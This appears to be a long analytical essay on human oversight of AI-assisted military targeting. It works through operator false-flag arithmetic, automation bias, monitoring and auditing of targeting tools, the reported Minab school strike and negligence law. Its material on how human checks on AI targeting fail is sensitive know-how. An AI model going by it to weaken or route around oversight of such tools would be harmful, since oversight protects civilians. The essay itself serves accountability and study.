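Even a fairly good operator may leave a lot of errors on a target list. Suppose a system examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. It finds 90 of these and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900, or 198. The operator receives 288 flags, of which

90 / 288 ≈ 31%

are right. Suppose the operator approves all 90 real targets and catches 80% of the false ones. About 40 false ones still get through, so the final list has about 130 entries and nearly a third of them are wrong. The operator never sees the ten real targets that the system missed.

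The civilians in the West Point comparison resisted 82% of the AI's wrong advice, which is roughly equivalent to catching 80% of false flags. At the cadets' estimated rate, about 16 false targets would get through. This is only a rough guide because the aircraft test was a different task, but 16 harmless vehicles on a strike list would still be a lot.

To make the list 95% correct, the operator would have to catch nearly 98% of the false flags. Improving the system might be easier. The table compares a system that wrongly flags 2% of harmless objects with one that wrongly flags 0.2%, assuming both find 90 real targets.

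| Harmless objects flagged | False flags caught by the operator | False targets approved | Share of the approved list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (198) | 80% | 40 | 31% |
| 2% (198) | 50% | 99 | 52% |
| 0.2% (20) | 80% | 4 | 4% |
| 0.2% (20) | 50% | 10 | 10% |

The last row allows for operators becoming less careful with a better tool. Even if their catch rate falls from 80% to 50%, the better tool leaves a quarter as many false targets as the worse one did with a careful operator. Because of automation bias, a catch rate measured with the old version may not apply to the new one, but that isn't a good reason to keep a tool inaccurate.

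Reviewing all 288 flags takes 96 minutes without a break at 20 seconds each, and more than nine and a half hours at two minutes each. If a headquarters wants the list in an hour and a half, the operator has less than 20 seconds per flag, which limits how carefully they can check each one, whatever the headquarters' policy on human control.

### Judgement that runs out

An operator who makes near-identical decisions for ninety-six minutes gets tired, but the last flag deserves as much care as the first. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, propose treating judgement as a finite resource that people use up as they make decisions and recover with rest. They write that a nap is therefore sometimes "the operationally sound decision". Experienced people may need less of the resource for the same decision, while stress and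 fatigue leave everyone with less of it.

Wood and Rebera want to keep human judgement for more than catching mistakes. They draw on the Aristotelian idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a situation without working through a set of rules. For example, a person may hesitate on noticing that an enemy soldier is bathing, even though a system has correctly identified the soldier as a lawful target. Wood and Rebera argue that no one can train a system on every fact that might matter, whereas people can notice such a fact even when they aren't looking for it. They think people can also use this ability to learn when the machine is near its limits, much as Wood's dog handlers do with their dogs.

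They conclude that the default should be not to use an opaque system, meaning one whose workings its users can't follow. A commander should use one only when doing without it would use up the judgement needed for later decisions, and when neither a more predictable system nor another person can take on the work. In their example, a commander can handle the present threat but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front. The commander might then let a system sort surveillance data or intercept incoming missiles and drones, and keep the other decisions. A superior who knows that a subordinate lacks the necessary judgement should take the decision away from them.

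An example with invented numbers shows why it is useful to treat an operator's attention as a finite resource. If the operator catches 90% of the false flags in the first half of the review and 60% in the second, about 50 false targets get through. If a fresh operator takes over halfway and also catches 90%, the number falls to about 20. In this example, changing operators would help more than another training lecture on automation bias.

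Wood and Rebera suggest that people who have delegated tasks should finish the day with almost no judgement left, because otherwise they delegated too much. This seems dangerous, because an emergency can come at the end of the day. A Patriot crew needs most of its judgement in what one general described to Hawley as the "one minute of panic" after a day of boredom, so a commander should keep some in reserve.

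It is also hard to know how much judgement is left. Wood and Rebera offer no way to measure it, and they regard a commander's estimate as highly subjective. They rely on honesty, courage and self-knowledge to make the estimate sound, but tired people are often bad at noticing how tired they are. A unit can at least limit shifts and compare the errors people make at the start and end of them.

### Are people any better than the machine?

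One objection is that human judgement is also unreliable in war. Frightened, angry and exhausted people make terrible mistakes, as the crew of the Vincennes did. If the machine makes fewer mistakes, an operator who overrules it may do more harm than good. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, a Perry World House commentary, makes the related point that the main danger of military AI lies in how people use it and sometimes over-rely on it.

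Adding a person doesn't automatically add safety. Suppose a machine classifies 1,000 objects as friendly or hostile and gets 50 wrong, while an operator working alone would get 100 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on 140 objects, and the machine will be right on 95 of these. An operator who always overrules the machine will double the errors to 100, while one who always defers to it will leave them at 50, the same as with no operator.

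But disagreement is useful information. If the unit holds fire on those 140 objects and a closer look gets 90% of them right, 14 errors remain. Adding the five objects that both the machine and the operator got wrong brings the total to 19 errors, far fewer than either made alone. The operator helps despite making twice as many errors as the machine. This works only if the operator judges each object before seeing the machine's answer, because otherwise many of the disagreements will disappear.

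Operators can catch the machine's errors only if they have time for a closer look. When dozens of missiles are incoming, holding fire may kill the people the system is meant to protect. Despite the criticism of Patriot's automatic mode, Hawley accepts that such attacks require a high level of automation and that operators who intervene too much could be overwhelmed. People still have to decide beforehand when to switch that mode on, and to keep friendly aircraft out of its way. A strike on a parked vehicle can usually wait, so the case for letting the machine decide alone is much weaker.

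Average error rates also don't distinguish between kinds of error. A machine might confuse a launcher with a lorry less often than a person does, but fail to recognise that people are surrendering. A fair comparison requires testing both on the same cases, including awkward ones, and counting mistaken attacks separately from missed targets.

### What the operator needs

An army can reasonably rely on an operator to catch the machine's errors if the operator has enough time, independent information, practice with the machine's failures and the freedom to refuse. Lacking one of these can make the others useless. For example, extra time won't help an operator who sees only the machine's score, and an operator whose superior forbids rejections can't act on good information.

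Headquarters should use trials to set how long operators get to check each flag. If operators need 90 seconds to catch 95% of false flags, a headquarters that gives them 20 seconds can't claim they will catch 95%. When flags arrive faster than operators can check them, the extra ones should wait or expire, and nobody should treat an unchecked flag as approved.

Independent information means evidence that didn't pass through the same software. For the launcher tool, it could be the original video, a patrol's report or a radar track. For Patriot, a safe corridor would have given crews a reason to doubt the system when it labelled something flying along it a missile. Operators should record what they see before the tool's score appears, at least in a sample of cases, so the unit can measure how much the score influences them.

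Practice has to include the tool's failures, because an operator who has only seen it succeed has had no chance to learn what a mistake looks like. Hawley wants "tough cases" that stretch crews, though simulators can't easily reproduce the most extreme situations. Units can also insert flags known to be false into ordinary work, with a safeguard that removes them before they reach a target list. If an operator catches 40 out of 50, the estimated catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 66% to 90%.

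How freely operators can refuse depends partly on the screen. If approving a box takes one click and rejecting it requires a written explanation, tired operators will approve more boxes. The screen should also make clear what each action will do. A clearer screen might have saved the F-18. Much also depends on superiors, who can discourage refusals just by praising whoever clears the most flags. They could instead check a sample of approvals as closely as they check rejections.

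## Who examines a system once it is in use?

A superior who samples an operator's approvals belongs to the same unit, and may have set the time limit that caused the operator's mistakes. People outside the unit also need to examine the system, and they do four jobs that are often all called "oversight". Monitoring measures how well a system performs while troops use it. An investigation reconstructs one incident. An audit checks whether an organisation follows the rules that bind it. In democratic oversight, elected politicians decide whether the whole activity should continue, and on what terms.

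| Job | Who usually does it | What they may see | Who can ignore them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Technical staff, testers, sometimes the vendor | Logs, samples of output, reports of harm | A commander who wants the tool tonight |
| Investigation | Officers whom the command appoints; outside bodies such as the United Nations (UN) | Insiders: whatever the command releases. Outsiders: satellite images, wreckage, witnesses | The command, and the minister who decides what to publish |
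| Audit | Inspectors general; GAO | Policies, staffing, project files, interviews | The department, because auditors can usually only recommend |
| Democratic oversight | Legislators and their staff | Briefings, leaks, and documents they can force a ministry to hand over | Ministers, unless a majority is willing to use its powers |

Doing one of these jobs well doesn't make up for neglecting another. A tool that performs very well on average can still contribute to a disaster, and a department can hold every meeting its rules require without counting how often its tools are wrong.

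### Monitoring a tool in service

Air Force Times describes an Air Force targeting AI that was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while rating its confidence at 90%. Daniel Simpson, the general who described it, called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

A unit can detect a large shortfall in a tool's accuracy with a few checks a day. Suppose someone checks 20 of the tool's outputs each day, and the unit stops using it if fewer than 15 are right. A tool that is 90% accurate will fail this check only about once in 90 days, while one that is 25% accurate will fail it practically every time. A small decline is much harder to notice. If accuracy slips from 90% to 85%, the tool will still fail on only about 7% of days. The unit would need to combine several hundred checks to see that decline clearly, and start again whenever the vendor changed the model.

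These checks only work if the person checking can find out what the right answer was. A second drone may be able to confirm that an object on a road is a lorry, but after a missile has destroyed a building, somebody has to ask who was inside. In 2022 the Pentagon formalised a programme for this, Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response, with about 200 staff. According to ProPublica, they were supposed to map where civilians were before an attack, look into reports of harm afterwards, and use the lessons in training.

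Most of that work has stopped. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the programme's coordinating centre by about 90%. He also cut the civilian casualty team at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, from ten people to one. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* adds that only a handful of posts were restored during the war with Iran. Because so few people are looking for mistaken strikes, a low count is weak evidence that the targeting tools work.

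Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that generative models make monitoring more important because they do many tasks and change constantly, so "test now, deploy forever" no longer works. Under its strategy, the Pentagon is to adopt the newest models within 30 days of release. In a June memorandum, President Trump asked for AI that is reliable and controllable, but Kane and Chaudhry point out that the memorandum assigns no office or money to ensuring this. They want the Pentagon to adopt AI widely, so they aren't objecting to speed itself.

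### What an investigator needs to see

When a strike goes wrong, an investigator has to work out what each person knew at the time. For a decision that AI helped to make, that requires at least:

- the exact version of the model, with its settings and any instructions the integrator had added;
- the data that went in, and the date of each item;
- the output as the operator saw it, preferably as a picture of the screen;
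- what the operator did, in order, and how many seconds each step took;
- who authorised the strike, what that person had in front of them, and what limits they set.

The original output matters because a language model can answer the same question differently on a second run. An investigator who repeats the question a month later, on a newer version of the model, learns very little about what happened.

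Items missing from a log can also shift the blame. Suppose a strike destroys a lorry that the launcher tool had marked. The log shows that the box appeared at 14:02:10 and that the operator accepted it four seconds later. On that evidence, the operator was careless. But suppose a fuller log shows that the picture was 42 minutes old and that the screen didn't display its age. Then the integrator has to explain why the screen left it out. If 60 boxes were waiting and headquarters had ordered the operator to clear them by 14:10, the operator had less than eight seconds for each, and headquarters has to explain its order too.

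The unit shouldn't hold the only copy of these records. If the software sends a second copy to an office outside the command as events happen, nobody can cover up a bad strike by changing the log later. To keep the army's methods secret, that office can encrypt its copy and limit who can open it.

### Candour and blame

A log can show that an operator approved the box around a vehicle in four seconds, but not why. The operator may already have been studying the vehicle for ten minutes. Operators are the best people to ask about their decisions, but they also have the most to lose by answering.

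Military aviation has a partial solution. After a serious crash, the US Air Force can run two inquiries. A safety board promises witnesses confidentiality and uses what they say only to prevent another accident. A separate board then gathers its own testimony and produces a public report that lawyers can use. Both boards get the physical evidence, so confidentiality covers what a pilot admits to the safety board but not the flight recorder data.

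The case for confidential reporting is strongest for near misses. If operators reject twenty false detections a month but fear that each report will count against them, headquarters may hear about only two, and the vendor may never learn that its model confuses launchers with cement mixers.

Copying this for targeting raises a problem, though. The people who die in a military plane crash usually belong to the air force that investigates it, and their colleagues badly want to know the cause, whereas the victims of a mistaken strike are often foreign civilians with no access to either inquiry. A confidential finding that a commander had ignored a warning could conceal a crime. So the promise should cover statements by people who report mistakes, but not the logs, the orders or any evidence of a deliberate crime.

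Witnesses also have to believe any promise that their answers won't be used to punish them. Horvitz and colleagues quote a description of the Pentagon's lawyers as advising both on investigations into alleged incidents and on commanders' decisions about punishment. An operator who knows this may reasonably wonder whether an honest answer will be used in those decisions. Assigning separate staff to investigations and punishment would help, as would a few public examples of people who admitted mistakes and kept their jobs.

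### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during classes. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's final count as 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Other counts differ, with Iranian state media reporting 168 children killed.

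The physical facts are fairly well established. Just Security notes that munitions experts found missile fragments consistent with a Tomahawk, that video showed one striking the naval base next door on the same date, and that no other country in the war is known to operate them. The base belongs to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the school building was once part of it. The New York Times (2026) found that the building had been fenced off between 2013 and 2016. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Google Earth shows an outdoor play area there as early as 2017. Evidence that the building was no longer military had therefore been publicly available online for about nine years.

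Why Americans fired at it is less certain, because most public information about the official inquiry comes from unnamed people. In March, people briefed on its preliminary findings told The New York Times that Central Command officers had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data (quoted in FlowingData, 2026). According to Samaa TV, officers are supposed to check the agency's old information against newer satellite images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

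According to The Decoder, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst flagged the changes at the site in 2019, years before the strike, but nobody saw the note because the relevant systems weren't connected. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* describes warnings that the US ignored. If nobody received the note, nobody could have ignored it, and the fault lies mostly with whoever left the systems unconnected.

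By September the list of causes had grown. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that cited officials involved in the unreleased review. They listed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan's headline goes further than that list by blaming AI itself, when it was people who relied on it too much. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people outright. Semafor also reports that it was unclear whether anyone had asked for a comparison of old and new images. Without one, reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target.

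AI had a large part in the campaign. Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Kane and Chaudhry. In the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's chief AI officer describes Maven also matching targets with the units best placed to hit them and proposing ways to attack. None of this shows that Maven or Claude put the school on a target list or was involved in the strike on it.

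Neither company accepts that its product was to blame. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). It is believable that he didn't know, because the court in San Francisco had found that Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon types into Claude. For the same reason, his answer doesn't clear Claude. Palantir's claim is also hard to assess while the evidence stays secret.

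The administration's account has changed several times. Trump first blamed Iran, and Hegseth alleged in March that Iran was using schools to launch attacks. Hegseth also announced an investigation, and Trump said he would accept its results, according to Hürriyet Daily News. By June, Trump was saying, "Nobody did that on purpose." He is probably right, but that doesn't explain why nobody checked.

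### Which record would settle it?

Each explanation points at different people, and for each there should be a record that could support it or rule it out.

| Explanation | Whom it points to | Record that would help decide |
|---|---|---|
| The database entry was out of date | The Defense Intelligence Agency | Who last checked the entry, when, and against which image |
| The 2019 warning got lost or ignored | Whoever left the systems unconnected, or whoever read the note and did nothing | A log of who opened the note |
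| Nobody compared old images with new ones | Central Command's targeting officers | Requests for an image review, and the replies |
| Too few people remained to check | Hegseth and the officials who made the cuts | Staff numbers and completed checks, before and after |
| People accepted what Maven showed them | Operators, and commanders who set the pace | Screen records, and the time from display to approval |
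| Maven or Claude introduced the error | Palantir, Anthropic or the integrator | Model version, input data and original output |

Several of these could be true together. If the database was wrong before any software read it, AI didn't create the error. But Maven might have displayed an old entry beside new ones without showing its age, like the stale boxes in the launcher example. An officer might have looked at a recent picture if given an hour, but probably not if given only a minute. Blaming "humans, not AI" is therefore too simple, because the software may have made the human mistake more likely, depending on what was on the screen.

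The most useful fact may be the date when the school's coordinates first appeared on a strike list. A building doesn't move, so nobody needed to check it at the last minute. If comparing images takes 15 minutes per target, checking 1,000 fixed targets takes 250 hours, or one ten-hour day for 25 analysts. If the coordinates had been on a list for months, the speed of the first day is a poor excuse for not checking them. If Maven produced them that morning, the officials who wanted 1,000 targets in a day bear much more responsibility.

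An investigator should also find out whether the error at Minab was isolated. Suppose an outside team picks 300 of the campaign's 13,000 targets at random and finds no other out-of-date entries. By the rule for clean trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 130 mistaken targets. If the team instead finds three, the problem is in the database or the checking, and disciplining the officers who handled the school target won't fix it.

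### A finished report that nobody can read

The Pentagon had not released any findings from its investigation by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Bloomberg had reported in October that the investigation had been nearly finished for months, and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold it until after the congressional elections on 3 November at the earliest.

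Some delay is normal in wartime. The report may reveal how the US gathers intelligence, and publishing it too early could spoil a disciplinary case. But neither reason relates to an election. The claim about the timing comes from unnamed people, and publishing a redacted summary would be an easy way to answer it.

There are also doubts about the inquiry itself. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* describes an independent investigation that began in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. It also relays a CNN report about a separate intelligence review, which the military would normally carry out after such an error. An official told CNN that nobody had done a detailed analysis and that Central Command had "locked down the investigation, blocked anyone from looking into it". Central Command's officers reportedly produced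 the coordinates for the strike, so if the official is right, the command decided what people examining its own work could see. One anonymous quotation doesn't prove this, but the command's log of access requests and its replies would.

Outsiders have been better able to assess the physical evidence than the decisions. In September a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the US had committed a war crime, and called the school "clearly identifiable". The State Department said it didn't consider the report credible. The mission could judge the building's appearance but could not read Central Command's logs. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had already argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

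Congress can in principle obtain the logs. Six Democratic senators asked for an explanation in March, and lawmakers demanded the findings again in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Because they were in the minority, they could not compel a response. In September, witnesses at a hearing in Washington told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI helps to make (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The members still didn't have the record that would show how human approval had worked at Minab.

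This may change soon. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027, and the law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. *Hegseth after GOP midterm losses* (Brest, 2026) reports that Hegseth answered calls for more oversight with a defiant video. A subpoena is much stronger than a letter, but an administration can fight one in court for months. Scrutiny of a strike in February 2026 also depended on an election eight months later, in which most people were voting about other issues.

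### GAO's audit of October 2026

An investigation of Minab would explain one strike. At the request of the Senate Armed Services Committee, GAO examined more broadly whether the Pentagon has the people and procedures to use AI responsibly. Its auditors looked at the Pentagon's guidance, examined AI uses from selected parts of the department, and interviewed officials in the office of the chief digital and AI officer. Because they were auditing an organisation, they reported no error rate for Maven or any other tool.

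The standard was the Pentagon's own 2022 plan for responsible AI, which assigned 64 lines of effort to offices across the department. Officials told GAO that one of the first to be completed was appointing people to lead the others. That was a sensible place to start, but appointments are among the easiest things to finish and are little evidence of progress on the rest.

By February 2026, the Pentagon's AI oversight office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The department reported 378 uses of AI that month, or 126 for each person in the office. Even with all ten posts filled, there would have been almost 38 each. The office wasn't vetting all of these alone, because the army, navy and other branches do much of the detailed work.

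The office's duties can also conflict. Its responsible-AI division told GAO that its job was to speed up adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, while also removing policy barriers. Good testing can help adoption, because troops will use a tool they have reason to rely on. But when a test goes badly, the same officials have to choose between keeping to the schedule and acting on the result. In August 2025 the department also had the chief AI officer report to an under secretary instead of the deputy secretary, which added a level between the officer and the top of the department when there are unwelcome findings to report.

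The official meaning of "responsible AI" has also shifted. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy defined it partly as using models free from vendors' restrictions on lawful military use. A project could meet that part of the definition without anyone measuring its models' error rates.

GAO recommended clear roles in the forum for responsible-AI problems, and that the chief AI officer set how often the forum meets and act on the shortage of staff. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on similar AI issues. The suggestion to Congress shows how weak an auditor's powers are. GAO can't order the Pentagon to hire seven people, but it can report publicly that its advice was not followed and ask Congress to step in.

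### Who audits the auditors?

An auditor of military AI usually needs the audited body's permission to see secret files and its staff to explain them. An inspector general works inside the department it examines. An officer investigating a strike may hope for a promotion from the commander whose decisions are in question. The Minab investigators faced pressure from President Trump, who had publicly blamed Iran when their work was far from finished.

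GAO is better placed because it answers to Congress, which funds it. But it depends on the Pentagon for information. The figure of 378 uses came from the Pentagon's count, and GAO can't easily discover a use that nobody reported.

Auditors should choose their own sample of case files, a protection that takes almost no extra effort. Suppose a unit has 500 files, 10 of which contain serious mistakes, and an auditor has time to read 50. If the auditor picks them at random, the chance of finding at least one of the ten is about 65%. If the unit picks them, it can reduce that chance to zero without forging anything. The auditor also needs to check the list of 500 against another source, such as the record of munitions fired, in case the unit has left out the worst cases.

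Auditors can make mistakes too, or go easy on people they have come to like. Another body could test them, much as units test operators with false flags, by planting a few known faults in a set of practice files and counting how many the auditors find. When a journalist or a court uncovers the facts of a case that the auditors had passed, that body could also go back to see what they missed. If an audit office had approved Central Command's target database in 2025, for example, it could learn a lot from a review of that approval after Minab.

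Secrecy makes this examination harder, but people outside the command, such as judges and cleared legislative staff, can still read secret files. They could publish a short answer to a precise question, such as whether anyone at Central Command had looked at an image of the school taken after 2016, without revealing which satellite took it. But someone outside the command must already hold a copy of the records. Otherwise the command can delay the review indefinitely, and the people who remember what was on the screen will retire or forget.

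## When is a person negligent?

Once someone outside the command has the records of a mistaken strike, they can ask whether it resulted from carelessness or bad luck. A person is negligent if they fail to take the care that a reasonable person in the same role would have taken against a foreseeable harm. Lawyers usually divide negligence into parts: the person owed somebody a duty of care, they breached it, and the breach caused a foreseeable harm.

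*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on liability for harm involving AI agents, traces the duty of care in British law to a 1932 case about a woman who said she found a snail in her ginger beer. The ruling requires people to take reasonable care not to injure their "neighbours", meaning anyone their conduct closely affects. The drivers in the drone video are neighbours of a person who tests the launcher tool in this sense, even though they never meet. However, courts are often reluctant to apply ordinary negligence law to combat.

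If any part is missing, the person is not negligent. A tester who skips the snow trials has breached a duty, but if the army only ever uses the tool in the desert, the breach harms nobody. If the tool marks a lorry in snow but the commander had already decided to fire because of a patrol's report, the tester's breach didn't cause the harm.

Breach is often the hardest part to judge, because nobody can take every precaution. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand proposed comparing the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Omitting the precaution is negligent if

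B < P × L.

Whether skipping a check is negligent depends partly on the danger of waiting. Suppose the tool marks a vehicle in snow as a launcher, but there is an 8% chance that the vehicle is harmless, with two people inside. A second drone pass would catch nine in ten of these mistakes, so it would save an average of 0.08 × 0.9 × 2 ≈ 0.14 lives. The pass takes five minutes. If a real launcher has a 2% chance of firing in that time and killing three people, the delay would lose an average of 0.92 × 0.02 × 3 ≈ 0.06 lives, and skipping the pass is negligent. If the chance of firing is 50%, the delay would lose about 1.4 lives, and skipping the pass is reasonable.

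No commander will have numbers this exact, and Hand's formula comes from American civil law, not the law of war. But a commander who never asks how long a second pass would take can't have weighed that delay against the harm it might prevent.

### Accident, recklessness and intent

Devitt's *Bad, Mad, and Cooked*, a chapter on responsibility for civilian deaths, calls a person negligent if they fail to consider a probable harm, and reckless if they foresee the harm and do nothing to prevent it.

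| Kind of fault | State of mind | What the commander did |
|---|---|---|
| None (accident) | Took reasonable care | Used a tool with 3,000 clean trials in snow, and a second source agreed with it |
| Negligence | Missed a risk that a reasonable commander would have seen | Never asked whether anyone had tested the tool in snow |
| Recklessness | Saw the risk and took it without good reason | Read "not tested in snow" and used the tool anyway to please a general |
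| Intent | Meant to kill, or knew that death would follow | Recognised a timber lorry and fired to frighten other drivers |

The driver's family suffers the same loss in every row. Whether the commander was negligent or reckless depends on what they were thinking, which is hard to prove without a record of what they had read. Very serious negligence can also be a crime. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* quotes the British test, which requires "such disregard for the life and safety of others" that the conduct deserves criminal punishment.

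### What Article 57 asks of people

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I is the closest thing to a duty of care in the law of war. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm, and must not attack if they expect that harm to be excessive in relation to the military advantage. If it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, the attackers must cancel or suspend the attack. The article also requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations, including troop movements before any fighting.

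Quéguiner, who was a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reads the duty to verify as one of diligence, not result, in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (2006). A commander can therefore make a mistake without breaking the rule. On this reading, an army needn't own sophisticated sensors, but it must use the best means reasonably available to it. Attackers in doubt must get more information before they fire, and if time has passed since they planned the attack, they must check that nothing has changed. The need to check again applies directly to stale boxes and old database entries.

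For targets that appear suddenly, Quéguiner accepts a faster analysis based on criteria people set beforehand, as long as it still allows real precautions. This is difficult in practice. In Iraq in 2003, American estimates of civilian harm reportedly worked rather well for planned targets but badly for sudden ones.

Several people can be at fault for one attack. Quéguiner writes that the chain of decision-making has "as many levels of liability as there are links". Intelligence officers are responsible for unreliable information. Planners can't be expected to know every target personally, but they are responsible if they have good information and still choose wrongly through incompetence, negligence or bad faith.

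The word "feasible" protects people from being judged in hindsight. When Algeria joined the protocol, it declared that "feasible" means feasible given the circumstances, information and means available at the time, according to treaty records from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. Austria similarly reserved the right to judge commanders on the information "actually available" when they made their decisions.

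This is fair, but it could reward a commander who knows little because they never asked. The duty to find out more when in doubt removes that excuse. If one call to the testers would have revealed the missing snow trials, the information was available, even if the commander never had it.

The Cove criticises published Australian doctrine for not yet setting out how a commander should meet these duties when an AI system recommends the target. The general test is still what a reasonable commander would have done. Without an agreed procedure, though, the commander will have little guidance to follow, and an investigator will have little to compare the commander's conduct with.

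### Why carelessness is rarely a war crime

The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, normally punishes only people who act with "intent and knowledge". Under Article 30, a person intends a result if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowing that it might occur isn't enough. Under Article 32, an honest mistake of fact excludes guilt if it means the person lacked the required intent or knowledge. An operator who sincerely believes that a timber lorry is a launcher doesn't intend to attack a civilian, however careless the belief.

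Breaking Article 57 is not in itself a war crime, as the law professor Afonso Seixas Nunes explains in *Scapegoats!*, a chapter of *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (2024). A failure to verify a target can be evidence that a commander meant to hit civilians. On its own, the failure breaches the law of war, but no international court is likely to punish it.

Command responsibility seems to avoid this problem, because it covers some commanders who didn't know what their subordinates were doing. Under Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, superiors can be liable for a subordinate's breach if they had information that should have alerted them to it and didn't take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies to military commanders who "should have known" that their forces were committing crimes or about to do so. Civilian superiors, such as ministers,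 are liable under that article only if they knew about the crimes or "consciously disregarded" information that clearly indicated them.

But Article 28 requires a crime by somebody else. If a drone hits the wrong vehicle and the operator made an honest mistake, there is no crime for which the commander could be responsible, because a drone can't commit one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that governments have affirmed in UN talks that autonomous weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command. It also warns that such weapons may act faster than a commander can intervene. If they do, most of what a commander could do wrong happens before the launch, before any subordinate has acted.

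A careless strike can kill civilians without anyone having committed a war crime. Some scholars defend this, including the law professor Rebecca Crootof, whom Seixas Nunes quotes as arguing that if negligence were enough, "every commander would be a war criminal". The League of Nations came closer to expressly banning carelessness in 1938, when its assembly resolved that forces attacking military targets must not bomb civilians "through negligence", but states never made the resolution binding.

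Crootof is probably right that a tired officer who misreads a map shouldn't face the same charge as one who orders a massacre. That leaves lesser offences for the tired officer, and those exist mainly in national military law. An American service member commits dereliction of duty by failing, wilfully or through neglect, to perform a duty that they knew or should have known about. Britain has a similar offence of performing a duty negligently. Neither offence requires intent to harm, so both fit the launcher tool much better than the Rome Statute does.

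The weakness of disciplinary penalties is that a military decides whether to use them against its own people. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Devitt cites an account in which the military punished 12 of the 16 personnel involved, including a general, with measures such as removal from command, letters of reprimand and retraining. After the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the CIA dismissed one intelligence officer and reprimanded six senior managers. These penalties have some value, and the CIA did not punish only junior staff. But outsiders can't easily judge whether a reprimand was fair when the employer investigated the case, chose the penalty and withheld most of the file.

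### One strike, four sets of facts

The launcher tool draws a box around a vehicle on a snowy farm track and gives it a score of 0.93. An operator accepts the box, and a commander authorises the strike. The vehicle is a timber lorry, and the missile kills its driver and two passengers, though nobody meant to kill a civilian.

In the first version, the tester tried the tool on 60 harmless vehicles in snow, and it wrongly marked two. The tester deleted those results, and the commander received a report of 3,300 error-free trials "in all conditions". The tester's fault is worse than negligence, because they knew about the failures and hid them. The commander asked for evidence and was deceived. But if the report had mentioned only dry country, a reasonable commander would have seen the snow outside and asked about it, so a commander who didn't ask would be negligent too. Causation also matters.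 If this commander had ignored every other warning that winter, an honest report might have changed nothing, and the tester could be guilty of dishonesty without having caused the deaths.

An honest tester writes "Do not use in snow" as the first line of the report, but the commander uses the tool in snow anyway. The commander was reckless if they had read the line, and negligent if they had signed without opening the report. Using the tool might be justified if launchers were about to fire on a town and there was no other way to find them, but not if the commander only wanted to finish before dark. The operator isn't at fault unless they knew about the limit and had a chance to object.

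In the third version, the army had tested the tool properly in snow, but headquarters gave the operator ten seconds to decide, and the logs on the lorry were visible to anyone who looked closely. An investigator could show this clip, mixed in with others, to 20 trained operators who don't know which one matters. If 15 of them accept the lorry as a target when given ten seconds but only one does when given two minutes, most of the fault lies with whoever set the limit, since the lorry was parked on a farm track and the decision could have waited. If 19 of the 20 reject it within ten seconds, the original operator was probably careless.

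A test based on what operators usually do may not show what they should do. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand ruled against the owners of tugs that had no working radios to receive a storm warning, although few tugs carried them. A whole profession can be careless, and so can a whole unit that has got used to accepting everything the system recommends.

In the last version, the forester had covered the logs with a new kind of tarpaulin that happened to look like a launcher's in infrared. The developers had trained the tool on plenty of snow, the testers had recorded 3,000 clean trials, and a second drone with a different sensor had detected the same shape. The operator had two minutes. On these facts nobody was at fault, and the deaths were an accident. But if the same thing happens a month later, anyone who received the report on the first strike and did nothing is negligent, because the harm has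 become foreseeable.

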